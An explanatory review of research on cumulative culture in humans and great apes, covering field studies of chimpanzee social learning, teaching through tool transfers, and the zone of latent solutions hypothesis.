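# Whether cumulative cultural learning requires cognitive mechanisms absent in other apes

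## What cumulative culture is and what is in dispute

Cumulative culture is the build-up of skills, tools and knowledge over generations, as people learn from their predecessors and add to what they learned. Human technology depends on it. The other great apes (chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans, hereafter "apes") show little of it or none, and researchers disagree about why.

A chimpanzee can crack a nut by setting it on a hard surface and striking it with a stone. A person checking a route on a smartphone relies on a device that no single person could invent, an example given in the entry on cumulative culture in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, makes a similar distinction. An isolated individual can work out how to crack a nut with a hammer, but nobody can use the words of a language without copying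 them accurately from people who already speak it. Products of cumulative culture can also be simple. Even paper clips and dinner forks went through a succession of poorer versions before one design prevailed, according to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*.

In 1999, as Moore recounts, the psychologist Michael Tomasello pointed out that humans share about 99 per cent of their genetic material with their closest ape relatives, yet only humans have writing, markets and mass manufacture. He inferred that one fundamental change in cognition must explain the difference. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) quotes a passage in which Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson compare human societies with one another. The same brain lets the !Kung live in the Kalahari and the Inuit live north of the Arctic Circle, with very different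 tools and knowledge. On this view, much of what looks like human cleverness comes from inherited tools and knowledge that no single member of the group could replace.

### Culture and the ratchet

Social learning is learning influenced by others, whether the learner watches them, interacts with them or uses what they have left behind. Biologists now commonly use "culture" in a broad sense, to mean the knowledge and skills that animals acquire this way and usually pass on across generations.

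The choice of definition has settled arguments about primate culture before. *The evolution of the concepts of 'primate culture' in Western science* (Hansen and Fuentes, 2026) describes how the Japanese primatologist Kinji Imanishi separated two terms in 1952. He kept the ordinary word *bunka* for human culture and used *karachua* for learned behaviour that passes between members of a lasting group, so monkeys could have *karachua*. The American anthropologists Alfred Kroeber and Clyde Kluckhohn reviewed 164 definitions of culture and included the word "human" in their own synthesis, which excluded monkeys by definition.

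Few researchers now deny that apes have culture in the broad sense. Kalan and Tennie, one a specialist in wild apes and the other in captive apes, write in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* (2026) that the dispute over whether apes have culture could have ended around 2005. Instead, it shifted to which kinds of social learning apes use and whether human culture needs a special kind.

That question goes back to Tomasello, Kruger and Ratner (1993), in *Cultural learning*. They observed that human practices accumulate modifications. Someone changes a practice to suit a new need, and others acquire the changed version and keep it until somebody changes it again. They called this the ratchet effect, after the toothed device that lets a wheel turn only one way. Their example was the hammer, which developed from simple prehistoric tools to the steam-driven pile driver. Such a history requires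 faithful copying as well as invention, because an improvement that nobody reproduces faithfully is lost. Tomasello and colleagues therefore traced the large difference between human and animal products to "a small but very important difference in process": humans learn from one another with greater fidelity, because they can take another's point of view.

### How the definition changes the answer

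Mesoudi and Thornton found that researchers were using the term cumulative culture in several senses, often without saying which. They proposed four core criteria, which together are necessary and sufficient:

1. An individual or group behaves in a new way, or makes something new.
2. Others acquire the novelty by social learning.
3. The novelty improves performance on some measure, such as the yield of a foraging technique or the sharpness of a blade.
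4. The first three steps repeat, so that improvement follows improvement.

Each criterion rules out some cases. An invention that no one else learns is lost when its inventor dies, so it fails on social learning. Changes in popular first names pass from person to person but don't improve anything. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters introduced, but the tradition develops no further, so it fails on repetition.

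Much of human culture goes further, and for this Mesoudi and Thornton added five extended criteria.

| Extended criterion | What it means | Human example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional dependence | Later steps rely on earlier ones | Successive partial solutions to the Four Colour Conjecture in mathematics |
| Diversification | One line of development branches into several | The bow and the spear-thrower, two ways of launching a projectile |
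| Recombination | Elements of separate lines join | Patents that combine two or more earlier patents |
| Cultural exaptation | A trait takes on a new function | Iron door hinges, later used to hang ships' rudders |
| Cultural niche construction | A product creates new goals to work towards | Cars, which gave manufacturers a reason to develop rubber tyres |

By the core criteria, cumulative culture is not uniquely human. When Mesoudi and Thornton wrote, two animal studies met all four criteria, one on homing pigeons and one on the songs of zebra finches. In the pigeon study, an experienced bird flew home with a naive one. The experimenters then replaced the more experienced bird with another novice, and repeated this step to form a chain. By the end, the chains flew shorter routes than lone birds or pairs that stayed the same. In some experiments, chimpanzees switched to a more efficient technique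 after watching others. This meets the first three criteria, but those experiments did not examine whether improvement could continue.

So pigeons passed a test that chimpanzees had not. This counts against the view that cumulative culture is the mark of an advanced mind, and suggests that accumulation in this minimal sense does not require a mechanism found only in humans. However, the pigeons were refining one trait towards a fixed optimum, the most efficient way home. Mesoudi and Thornton knew of no non-human species that met any of the extended criteria, and they suspected that these, rather than the core criteria, explain human ecological success.

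Other definitions classify the cases differently. A popular one requires a result that no individual could invent alone. Schofield, McGrew and colleagues (2018), in *Cumulative culture in nonhumans*, report that no non-human species in an earlier review met this requirement, and they argue that most definitions are too imprecise to apply across species. The related "zone of latent solutions" hypothesis holds that ape culture stays within what individual apes could invent for themselves. Mesoudi and Thornton treat the inability to invent something alone as a consequence of their extended criteria and as a matter of degree. They also note that this inability is hard to test in people, because every adult participant has already learned from their culture.

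Derex (2021), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, distinguishes improving traits that exploit a given set of natural phenomena from expanding the set of phenomena exploited, and attributes the diversity of human culture to the second process. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, identify open-endedness, the capacity to keep producing new kinds of solutions, as what makes human culture unique, rather than accumulation.

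These choices affect what a mechanism would have to explain. A straighter route is no harder for the next pigeon to learn, and may be easier, but as mathematics grows, the next student has more to master, because calculus builds on arithmetic. Accurate copying should matter much more for mathematics. An experiment on a task like the pigeons' may therefore provide little evidence about how knowledge like mathematics accumulates.

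### Learning to fish for termites

The forms of social learning are easiest to tell apart in a single skill, such as termite fishing. *Dexterity and technique in termite fishing by chimpanzees* defines this as putting a probe, such as a stem or twig, into a termite nest and drawing it out with soldier termites gripping it in their jaws. The chimpanzee then eats the termites. In the Goualougo Triangle, Republic of Congo, the harder version of the task is fishing from an underground nest. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes how the chimpanzee drives a stout stick into the soil to open a tunnel and sniffs the stick to check that it has reached the nest. The chimpanzee then pulls the end of a thinner stem through its teeth to fray it into a brush, which more termites will bite, and feeds the stem down the hole.

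If a young chimpanzee grows up beside a mother who does this and later does it too, the least cognitively demanding explanation is enhancement, in which the mother's activity draws the youngster to the nest or to suitable stems and it discovers the rest by trial and error. Tomasello and colleagues thought that wild chimpanzees probably learn termite fishing this way. A youngster that follows its mother to a mound finds sticks on the ground, holes to poke them into and termites crawling on the sticks, so it can learn to fish without copying her method.

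In emulation, the youngster learns by watching that a stem pushed into a hole comes out with food on it, then pursues that result with whatever movements it likes. In know-how copying, the youngster learns how its mother gets the food. It might copy the way she draws the stem through her teeth, which is imitation, or the order of her steps, using the stout stick before the thin stem.

Researchers now draw the line between emulation and know-how copying differently. A young ape might study a finished brush-tipped stem and make a similar one using its own movements. Tennie, Snyder and Planer (2025), in *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying*, accept that at least some emulation of this sort transmits know-how, because the learner copies the product's form, though not the actions. In the 1990s researchers distinguished emulation from imitation and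 tied human culture to imitation. Kalan and Tennie write that both are now considered possible foundations for human-like culture. A finding that apes "only emulate" is therefore less significant than it once was, unless the researchers specify what the apes emulate.

Watching its mother may also trigger a behaviour that a young ape could have produced anyway, much as one person's laughter sets off another's. Tennie and colleagues call this know-how triggering. It can look exactly like copying, so a field observer who sees a mother and her offspring fish the same way cannot tell from that alone which has occurred.

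In teaching, the expert also contributes to the learning. *Tool transfers are a form of teaching among chimpanzees* (Musgrave, Morgan and colleagues, 2016) uses a functional definition, under which an animal teaches if it acts in the presence of a naive learner, loses or at least gains nothing by doing so, and thereby helps the other to learn. Goualougo mothers who hand over their fishing probes meet this definition, since they catch fewer termites afterwards and their young catch more. The definition does not require that the mother intend to instruct. The handover gives the youngster a good tool and a chance to practise, but does not show it how to make a brush tip. Tennie and colleagues class chimpanzee teaching of this type as help with *what* to use, not with *how* to do it.

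### Three claims in one

Arguments for a special human mechanism tend to conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that the mechanism is necessary for culture to accumulate, that apes lack it, and that in this respect apes differ from humans in kind and not merely in degree.

Necessity is the hardest to establish. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reports that, in experiments with people, teaching and language made accumulation more likely. But a mechanism can help without being required. The encyclopedia entry on cumulative culture cites evidence that emulation is enough for fairly simple tools when a learner can infer from the finished object how it was made. A mechanism may also be necessary for some products and not others, since a learner can tell much more from a finished clay pot about how it was formed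 than from a detoxified root about how it was treated.

The claim that apes lack a mechanism can mean either that they cannot use it or that they ordinarily do not. Tomasello and colleagues found that chimpanzees raised by humans reproduced both the results and the actions of a demonstration about as well as two-year-old children, while other chimpanzees rarely did. If upbringing can bring out imitation, its absence in most apes is partly due to how they grow up. A clear success or failure by one animal also does not settle whether its species could accumulate culture. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* stresses that accumulation happens in groups through repeated transmission, so a test of an individual can measure only the abilities that researchers think accumulation requires.

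Positions have softened on whether humans differ from other apes in kind or only in degree. Tomasello and colleagues wrote in 1993 of a uniquely human form of learning. Tennie and colleagues now describe the human propensity to transmit know-how as different from that of apes "quantitatively, if not qualitatively". If accumulation begins only above some threshold of ability, even a small difference of degree will lead to very different technologies when one species is slightly below the threshold and another slightly above it. A large difference in technology is therefore weak evidence of a large difference in cognition. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* (2026) refers to thresholds of this sort in individual problem-solving.

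### The rival explanations

Several competing explanations differ in which of the three claims they support. On the know-how copying account, humans readily copy how things are done, including long chains of action, while apes seldom or never do so spontaneously. Tomasello's shared intentionality account starts from the human ability to attend to something together with another person, each aware of the other's attention, and to pursue goals jointly. On the general mental capacity hypothesis, humans have more of the memory, planning and problem-solving power that apes also have, and culture requires no special faculty.

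A more specific proposal, about sequence memory, is that humans remember the order of events accurately enough to learn procedures with many steps, which apes would muddle or forget. Supporters of technical reasoning emphasise people's causal models of how a tool works, which let them predict what changing it would do. Others argue that children acquire the skills for learning from other people, including imitation, through culture itself. Moore favours Christian Kliesch's related idea that the explanation lies in infancy. Human babies take 8 to 12 months to move about effectively, compared with 3 to 5 months for chimpanzees, and in the meantime they learn about the world by watching their caregivers.

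The last explanation is based on population and way of life, since larger and better-connected groups produce more inventions and lose fewer of them. It is compatible with the cognitive accounts. *The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that foragers' high mobility and wide social networks beyond kin created the selective pressures under which accurate transmission and teaching evolved. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) report a computer experiment in which people and learning programs produced virtual artefacts. Human reasoning was important to the innovations, but groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time, and they did best when they were large and only partly connected.

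## What wild apes learn from and teach one another

Chimpanzees at Bossou in Guinea crack nuts only with stone hammers on stone anvils. Chimpanzees in the Taï Forest of Côte d'Ivoire also use wooden hammers and tree-root anvils. *The acheulean handaxe* cites this difference in questioning whether early human tools were cultural. Young chimpanzees in each forest may learn the local method from their elders. But the two populations live far apart, so the difference could also come from their genes or from the stones and branches available. Field workers had to establish which habits are cultural before they could ask whether ape culture accumulates.

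### The method of exclusion

In 1999 Andrew Whiten and colleagues from several long-term chimpanzee sites used a process of elimination to identify cultural behaviours. They listed 65 behaviours and compared how common each one was across sites. When chimpanzees at one site regularly did something that those at another did not, the team asked whether ecology could explain the difference, for example because the prey or raw material was missing. They judged 39 of the behaviours probably cultural. The survey drew on 151 years of observation, according to *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* (Whiten and Rutz, 2025). Carel van Schaik and colleagues applied the same reasoning to orangutans in 2003, and later work extended it to gorillas.

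Field workers call this the method of exclusion, because it infers culture by ruling out other explanations. Whiten and Rutz point out that it can go wrong in two ways. It can miss traditions that suit local conditions, because ecology seems to explain them. By that rule, Inuit winter clothing would not count as culture, because it suits the Arctic cold. The method can also count habits as culture when each animal has learned them on its own, in response to conditions that nobody measured. If the ants at one site bite harder than those elsewhere, each chimpanzee there may discover for itself that using a longer stick hurts less. Researchers can check the factors they think of, but they cannot prove that no others are involved.

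Later studies have reduced the risk of such errors. Christophe Boesch and colleagues reported in 2020 on six sites in Central Africa where chimpanzees fish for termites in underground nests. Whiten and Rutz recount that the communities differed in how they combined techniques, postures and types of tool, and that neither the depth nor the structure of the nests explained the differences. A survey that recorded only whether each community fished for termites would have missed these differences.

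Comparing neighbouring communities also helps, because they share a habitat and exchange genes. *Cultural variation between neighbouring communities of chimpanzees at Gombe, Tanzania* (Pascual-Garrido, 2019) examined the termite-fishing tools of two adjoining communities. The same plants grew in both ranges, but the communities differed in which ones they chose. Captive groups allow even tighter control. In a Zambian sanctuary with four neighbouring enclosures, the habit of leaving a stem of grass in one ear appeared in one group and spread to most of its members. It is hard to imagine an ecological reason for this habit.

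Completely ruling out genes and ecology would show only that some kind of social learning maintains a difference between communities. Enhancement could do that, if chimpanzees simply picked up the kind of probe that earlier visitors had left at a mound. The argument about accumulation depends on whether a community could keep a technique that its members could not rediscover, and a local habit of this sort is weak evidence on that question.

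### New habits that spread, and one that did not

Field workers occasionally see a habit begin. At Sonso, a chimpanzee community in Uganda's Budongo Forest, the alpha male started to soak up water with moss, and others followed. Researchers had recorded which of them watched a moss-sponger before making a moss sponge themselves. They could therefore use network-based diffusion analysis, a statistical method that tests whether a behaviour reaches animals in the order that their contacts predict. Who had watched whom helped predict the spread of moss-sponging. This would not be expected if each chimpanzee had discovered the technique independently. Moss-sponging is now among the better-documented cases of a wild ape habit spreading by social learning.

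The same invention did not appear to spread at Ngogo, a community elsewhere in Uganda. *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees reveals developmental pathways* (Bădescu, McKerracher and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-year-old female there who drank from a clump of moss. Moss holds more water than the usual sponge of leaves and needs less preparation, but the researchers saw no other chimpanzee adopt it. Over 15 months they recorded 67 bouts of tool and object use by 36 young chimpanzees, and about half differed from what adults do. Most of these atypical behaviours were useless, such as dipping a stick into water to drink. The researchers counted three kinds as possible innovations, none of which appeared to spread.

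Bădescu and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may overlook what low-ranking youngsters do, or may prefer the tools they already know. The moss sponge at Sonso started with the highest-ranking male, which fits the first idea, though one case on each side proves little. The Ngogo case shows that a community can lose an improvement its members are able to make and use, so the ratchet can fail for social reasons, whatever the animals' capacity to copy.

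### Watching at close range

Most habits had already spread long before anyone was there to record the process. Researchers therefore study how young apes acquire them, and in particular "peering", the close and sustained watching of another animal's activity. Slania, Gómez-Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzee culture beyond the conspicuous*, followed 28 chimpanzees at Sonso for 1,136 hours. They recorded 358 episodes of peering, which they defined as one chimpanzee attentively watching another for more than three seconds from less than five metres away. The community uses no stick tools, so it was a good place to study what else chimpanzees learn.

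Peering at food rose through infancy, peaked at about five and a half years, and died out by early adulthood. Youngsters peered more when the food took more steps to process or was rare in the community's diet. They watched older animals far more than younger ones. Mothers attracted the most attention until the young were nearly six, partly because they were nearly always nearby. Once the team allowed for who was close by, the young watched unrelated chimpanzees more than their mothers from a little over three years of age. These patterns are what one would expect if the young were looking for information, since a youngster that merely liked company would have no reason to prefer difficult foods.

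Slania and colleagues listed 166 behaviours in the community, and chimpanzees peered at 69 of them. About half of all episodes were directed at feeding without tools, about a quarter at grooming, and only about one in twenty at tool and object use. In a population of western chimpanzees that uses tools more, Nodé-Langlois and colleagues (2025) found that about 92 per cent of peering was directed at feeding, much of it with tools, and recorded more than twice as many episodes per hour among the young. Chimpanzees seem to watch the behaviours that are difficult in their own community.

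Earlier surveys had recognised only two of the 69 behaviours as cultural. In *New Study Shows Chimpanzees Learn Everyday Survival Skills Through Rich Social Culture* (2026), Caroline Schuppli, the study's senior author, told The Debrief that researchers have long held animals to stricter standards than people, whose everyday ways of speaking, dressing and eating count as culture without further argument. Her point is fair, but the new figure of 69 is not comparable with the older one of 39, which counts behaviours that vary between populations. The new figure counts behaviours that a member of one community watched at least once, and it depends on how finely the observers divided them: eating a plant's flowers and eating its ripe fruit count separately, while two ways of eating the same fruit count as one. Chimpanzees may also watch behaviours that they would develop without watching. All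 primates groom, and a chimpanzee would presumably groom in some form without a model, even if it picks up details of style from others.

Peering may also serve purposes other than learning. Slania and colleagues checked whether it was a form of begging. Watchers never obtained the item by peering alone, whereas about two-thirds of the events that included active begging ended in a transfer. Chimpanzees did not peer more at high-ranking animals, so peering was probably not a gesture of submission. But about a third of the episodes of peering at grooming led to the two chimpanzees grooming each other, so some of these may have been requests to join in.

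There is better evidence for orangutans than for chimpanzees of what they do after watching others. *Animal cultures* describes how young orangutans selectively practised an activity after peering at it, and peered less as they became competent. Whiten and Rutz add that they spent the hour after watching on the same activity. Young orangutans are therefore very probably learning by watching. Field workers have documented peering in as many as 195 contexts, according to Whiten and Rutz. Slania and colleagues infer learning from whom and what the chimpanzees chose to watch, but did not measure whether a chimpanzee's technique changed.

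Isabelle Clark of the University of Texas at Austin and colleagues recorded more than 1,600 instances of peering at Ngogo over nine years. Yarbrough (2026) reports in *Adolescent Chimpanzees Learn to Feed and Groom by Watching Others* that peering at feeding peaked around weaning, as the young switched from milk to foods they had to find and process. Later it shifted towards harder or less familiar foods. Peering at grooming also rose around weaning, then peaked a second time in mid-adolescence, and adolescent females did more of it than males. Females usually leave at this age to join another community, where they must groom with strangers. Clark's team proposes that adolescence may have evolved partly as a time for learning social skills. That is a large conclusion to draw from one community, but the second peak is hard to explain if youngsters watch only to learn the basics.

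If newcomers do study local customs, habits can spread from one community to another through migration. Migration also gives a newcomer a reason to pay attention to how residents do things, even when her own way would work as well.

### Learned signals

Some things that apes learn have no best form for an individual to discover. Chimpanzees, like people, blow raspberries, the noise made by pushing air through closed lips. A study published in *PNAS* in November 2026 examined what the sound means to chimpanzees. They learn its meaning rather than inherit it, according to the Max Planck Society's *Chimpanzees learn when to use some of their calls*, which compares this to how people learn words.

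Learning the conventional use of a signal avoids one weakness of the method of exclusion. Termites and sticks are much the same everywhere, so chimpanzees may independently learn the same way of fishing. But a signal works only because others in the group respond to it in a particular way, so a lone chimpanzee would not discover its use from the forest. A youngster might still learn the convention without imitating anyone, by making the sound and noticing how others respond.

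Chimpanzees can use the same signal for different purposes. One example is leaf-clipping, in which a chimpanzee audibly tears a leaf. At Ngogo, adult males seeking to mate do about 90 per cent of the leaf-clipping, but Bădescu and colleagues saw a one-year-old male clip a leaf at his mother, who came back and let him climb on. He had either copied the adult courtship signal or arrived at the same action himself, and he used it to ask for a ride. Grooming styles also differ between communities. According to Slania and colleagues, chimpanzees at Ngogo scratch a partner with a poking motion, while those at Mahale in Tanzania use a stroking one.

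Conventions of this sort are good evidence of culture and poor evidence of accumulation. A stroke is no improvement on a poke.

### Tool sets and the movement of females

The strongest case for accumulation in wild apes concerns tool sets, in which a chimpanzee uses two or more tools in sequence to reach one food. The stout stick and brush-tipped stem of Goualougo form one such set. To take honey from a tree hive, chimpanzees pound the hive open, break into the inner chamber with another tool and swab out the honey with a third. Chimpanzees may have added the later tools to an earlier, simpler method, but this is hard to check because sticks and stems rot. Stone hammers do survive, and Whiten and Rutz cite excavations showing that chimpanzees have cracked nuts with them for more than 4,000 years, though this doesn't show that the method improved over that time.

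Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues (2024), in *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture*, used chimpanzee DNA to look for the missing history. Male chimpanzees stay in the community where they were born, while females leave at maturity, so genes shared between communities mostly come from females who moved. Those females could have brought their skills with them too.

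The team used genetic data from 240 chimpanzees in 35 communities, covering all four subspecies. Scientific American's *Chimps Share Knowledge like Humans Do, Spurring Innovation* describes two ways they dated past contact. Relatives share stretches of DNA that break into smaller pieces with each generation, and the team used these to reconstruct about 5,000 years of ancestry. Using genetic variants found in a few groups but rare elsewhere, they traced links back about 15,000 years. They then mapped 15 foraging behaviours across the same sites and sorted them by whether they need no tool, one simple tool or a tool set. Finally, they compared the genetic and behavioural networks to see whether genetically linked communities also shared behaviours.

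They found no such correspondence for the simplest behaviours, but a clear one for tool sets. Andrea Migliano, who led the work with Gunasekaram, attributes this to a difference in how easily chimpanzees invent them. If many communities can invent a simple technique independently, its distribution will have little to do with past contact between them, whereas a tool set so hard to invent that it rarely arises twice will be found mostly in communities that got it from one another.

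A second finding bears more directly on accumulation. Some sites have a complete tool set, while others have a simpler version, usually one or more of its components. Genetic markers also link these sites, according to the University of Zurich's *“Genetic Time Machine” Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures*. The team infers that chimpanzees built the complex versions by adding to or modifying the simple ones.

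The inference is reasonable, but it rests on geographic patterns rather than observed change. A genetic link shows that two populations had contact at some time, but not who brought what or in which order the parts of a tool set appeared. The same pattern would result if a community once had the whole set and then lost a piece of it. By contrast, Whiten and Rutz describe how researchers followed bighorn sheep for decades after wildlife managers moved them to new ranges in North America, as the herds' spring migrations lengthened and their timing improved. No one has a comparable record of a chimpanzee tool set changing over time.

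Using genes as evidence for culture is also awkward here. Under the method of exclusion, a match between behaviour and ancestry is a reason to doubt a cultural explanation, since related populations may share inherited dispositions, and populations with recent contact may live in similar forest. In this study, the match is the evidence for culture. The lack of a match for simple behaviours supports that reading, because a general effect of ancestry or habitat should have appeared there too. It does not fully rule out a genetic explanation, since inherited differences in dexterity or persistence might matter only for the hardest tasks.

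The result nonetheless complicates an older argument against accumulation in apes. *Untrained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii) Fail to Imitate Novel Actions* considered the brush-tipped probe, which other researchers had put forward as a case of cumulative culture. It proposed that the probe would not count as one if the same tool turned up in unconnected populations, because chimpanzees would then have reinvented it. Gunasekaram and colleagues' result makes it much harder to establish that populations are unconnected, since two sites hundreds of kilometres apart may have a history of contact that nobody suspected. Researchers need tests with naive animals to determine whether chimpanzees can invent a tool set without predecessors.

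Thomas Morgan, who argues that open-endedness distinguishes human culture, told Scientific American that the study was the best evidence yet that wild chimpanzee traditions have evolved cumulatively. Gunasekaram and colleagues themselves describe only a few instances, and they attribute the small number to limited contact between groups. Migliano also mentions strict hierarchies and the lack of spoken language. On this account, the way chimpanzees live does much to limit their culture.

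### When help counts as teaching

Besides learning from others who are going about their own business, apes might also get help from experts. Musgrave and colleagues applied a definition of teaching at Goualougo that Tim Caro and Marc Hauser proposed in 1992. Under this definition, a teacher must change its behaviour around a naive learner, and the change must disadvantage the teacher or bring it no immediate benefit. The learner must also acquire knowledge or a skill sooner or better than it otherwise would. In the standard example, adult meerkats give young pups scorpions with the sting removed, then supply intact ones when the pups can handle them.

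Field workers can usually see whether a learner is present, and they can often measure what the helper loses by helping. It is much harder to find out whether the help speeds up learning, and there is little evidence on this question from apes.

Boesch's classic observations, published in 1991, come from the Taï Forest, where young chimpanzees need years to master nut-cracking. Mothers left hammers and nuts beside an anvil for an infant to use, or let the infant take a good hammer and went to look for another. These acts meet the first two criteria, since the mother does something she would not do alone and loses time or nuts. Boesch saw something closer to instruction only twice in years of observation. One mother took a hammer from her struggling daughter and slowly and deliberately turned it into a good working position before cracking nuts with it. The daughter then kept to the same grip.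 Another mother repositioned a nut that her son had placed badly. These incidents are famous because they look like demonstration and correction.

Tool transfers are more common and easier to count. In 2020 Musgrave and colleagues compared Goualougo with Gombe, where chimpanzees simply push a stem into a mound above ground. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* reports that transfers from expert to novice were up to five to eight times as frequent at Goualougo. Mothers there most often transferred a tool actively, for instance by splitting it so that mother and offspring could both fish. Mothers at Gombe mostly let the youngster take the tool, and they were more likely to resist a transfer. Musgrave and colleagues proposed that mothers help more where the skill is harder to learn.

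That result would be important because it would mean that teaching grows along with the technology it supports. But it rests on a comparison of two populations that differ in many other ways, including general tolerance, so a third population is worth examining closely.

### Tool transfers at Dindefelo

Chimpanzees at Dindefelo, in the savanna of south-eastern Senegal, use sticks to fish for algae, termites and army ants. *Savanna chimpanzee tool and fruit transfers facilitate the transmission of technological behaviours* (Sánchez-Megías, Barciela and colleagues, 2026) reports 33 changes of possession in almost 15 hours of camera-trap footage collected at these fishing sites between 2017 and 2025.

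| Kind of transfer | What happened | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recovery | The recipient picked up a tool that its owner had just abandoned | 14 |
| Tolerated take | The recipient took the tool without begging, and the owner allowed it | 13 |
| Fragment | The recipient picked up a piece that had fallen from a tool in use | 3 |
| Steal | The recipient took the tool and the owner protested | 2 |
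| Proactive transfer | The owner offered the tool | 1 |

Only the tolerated takes and the single offer look like possible teaching, because an owner that has walked away gives up nothing and a victim of theft is not helping. Who received the tools also matters. Fourteen recipients were infants, but ten were adults, and four times a mother got a tool from her own offspring. Sánchez-Megías and colleagues therefore use the term "teaching" for transfers from skilled to inexperienced chimpanzees, excluding recoveries.

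To measure costs and benefits, they compared each animal's behavior in the 30 seconds or less before and after a transfer, again leaving out recoveries. Former owners spent less of their time using tools and made fewer insertions per second. Recipients made more insertions, and the share of their time in view that they spent using tools rose by more than 50 percentage points. Many animals walked out of the frame, so each model used only 4 to 11 transfers. Former owners did not eat significantly less after a transfer. Recipients ate more mouthfuls, but the increase was significant only in the versions of the model with four or five transfers.

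The main difficulty, which a larger sample would not remove, is that a chimpanzee that has just acquired a stick can do more fishing than it could without one, whatever it knows about fishing. The comparison shows that recipients gained and used a tool, and perhaps got more food, but not that they became any better at fishing. The same reservation applies to Goualougo, where the young caught more termites after receiving a probe. To meet Caro and Hauser's last criterion, researchers would have to follow youngsters for years and find out whether those who received more tools became skilled earlier. They would also have to account for the possibility that generous mothers are better models or simply spend longer at the nest.

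Two incidents from Dindefelo come closer to the everyday idea of teaching. In the first, a mother called Soukki was dipping for army ants near her daughter Saïsaï, aged between three and a half and four. When Saïsaï began to wander off, Soukki left her stick in the nest, went after her, took her by the arms and brought her back. Saïsaï pulled out the stick and ate the ants while her mother watched. Soukki appears to have intended to help, but Saïsaï had been dipping for ants with her own tool a few minutes before, so it is unclear what she learned.

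In the other incident, an infant was knocking a baobab fruit against a rock, too weakly to break it. A juvenile male beside him slapped and stamped on the rock, took hold of the fruit while the infant was still gripping it, and moved it in a pounding motion. Later the juvenile cracked a fruit open as the infant watched. Sánchez-Megías and colleagues suggest that the juvenile may have been encouraging the infant and then demonstrating. They add that he may instead have been reacting to the infant's movements or trying to steal the fruit, and he did end up eating one.

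Dindefelo loosely fits Musgrave's proposal. The tools there are simple, and passive tolerance was more common than active giving, as at Gombe. But savanna chimpanzees tend to be generally tolerant of one another, and the Dindefelo transfers include many between unrelated animals, so the three sites do not form a clear series.

### Demonstration, correction and explanation

A person teaching someone to make a brush-tipped probe could demonstrate by pulling the stem slowly through the teeth, correct a learner who frayed the wrong end, and explain that loose fibres give the termites more to bite. Field workers have seen possible demonstrations by apes a handful of times and corrections perhaps twice, and have reported nothing that resembles an explanation. Where apes do teach, they do so almost entirely by letting the learner have the tool, the food or the place.

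A youngster holding its mother's probe may be able to emulate the brush tip without any demonstration. But the probe does not show that somebody first drove a stout stick into the ground, or sniffed the stick's end to check that it had reached the nest. A human teacher can mention these steps, while a young chimpanzee has to see them done or rediscover them. An explanation also tells human learners why a step matters, and therefore what they can safely change, which they cannot learn directly from watching.

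## Can apes invent the same skills without a model?

Chimpanzees in a community may all fish for termites in the same way without the young having copied the technique from their elders, according to the zone of latent solutions hypothesis, which Claudio Tennie, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello proposed in 2009. A latent solution is a behaviour that each member of a species can work out without copying know-how. The zone is the full set of these behaviours, and under the hypothesis ape culture stays inside it. Social learning would then affect how often a behaviour appears in a community, but each ape would work out the form of the behaviour individually.

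Enhancement alone could then make communities differ. Where some chimpanzees crack nuts, the young grow up among nuts, stones and broken shells, and the habit can last for generations. It may never appear in an equally capable community where no chimpanzee has started it.

If the hypothesis is right, it explains why ape technology hardly builds up. An ape that has to work out each skill for itself can't begin where its mother left off, so its community can't keep an improvement that no individual could find alone. People have a zone of latent solutions too, but Tennie, Bandini and colleagues argue in *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures* (2020) that copying takes people beyond it. For example, nobody would write Shakespeare's plays word for word without access to the text.

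### Two telephone games

Tennie and colleagues use a party game to explain how similar behaviour can arise without copying. In the telephone game, players whisper a sentence down a line, each copying the one before. Errors build up, so "The fox jumps over the fence" may have become "chicken soup" by the ninth player.

In their second version, a separate whisperer stands behind each player, and every whisperer knows the sentence. A tap on the shoulder signals a player's own whisperer to speak. Only the tap passes down the line, so a player who hears "pence" instead of "fence" doesn't pass on the mistake. When Tennie and colleagues play both games with students, the sentence stays almost intact in the second.

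The game without copying between players therefore gives the more uniform result. The tap stands for forms of social learning that don't transmit know-how, such as finding a stone next to a nut, and the whisperer stands for an ape's own ability to work out the rest. Tennie and colleagues add that chimpanzees at a 4,300-year-old nut-cracking site seem to have used the same method as chimpanzees today. They argue that if the method had been copied, errors should have changed it by now, but they accept that a method with one clear best form could stay the same whether or not apes copied it.

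The analogy is imperfect because the whisperers all know the sentence in advance, whereas researchers disagree about whether every chimpanzee could learn to crack nuts without a model. The first game also exaggerates how fast a copied skill would drift, because a chimpanzee that copies nut cracking badly gets no nut, while players lose nothing by garbling the sentence.

Moss-sponging at Sonso could have spread through copying or through individual invention. Bandini and Tennie (2017), in *Spontaneous reoccurrence of "scooping", a wild tool-use behaviour, in naïve chimpanzees*, point out that the original analysis attributed 85 per cent of moss-sponging events to social transmission, but that the alpha male and the alpha female had each invented the sponge independently. If two members of one community could invent it, the others may have done so too once something prompted them to pick up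 moss.

### Two misreadings

Defenders of the hypothesis use "culture" in the broad sense, and they expect ape communities to differ from one another for long periods. Critics have sometimes taken the hypothesis to mean that apes have no culture, or that social learning hardly matters to them, but its defenders hold neither view.

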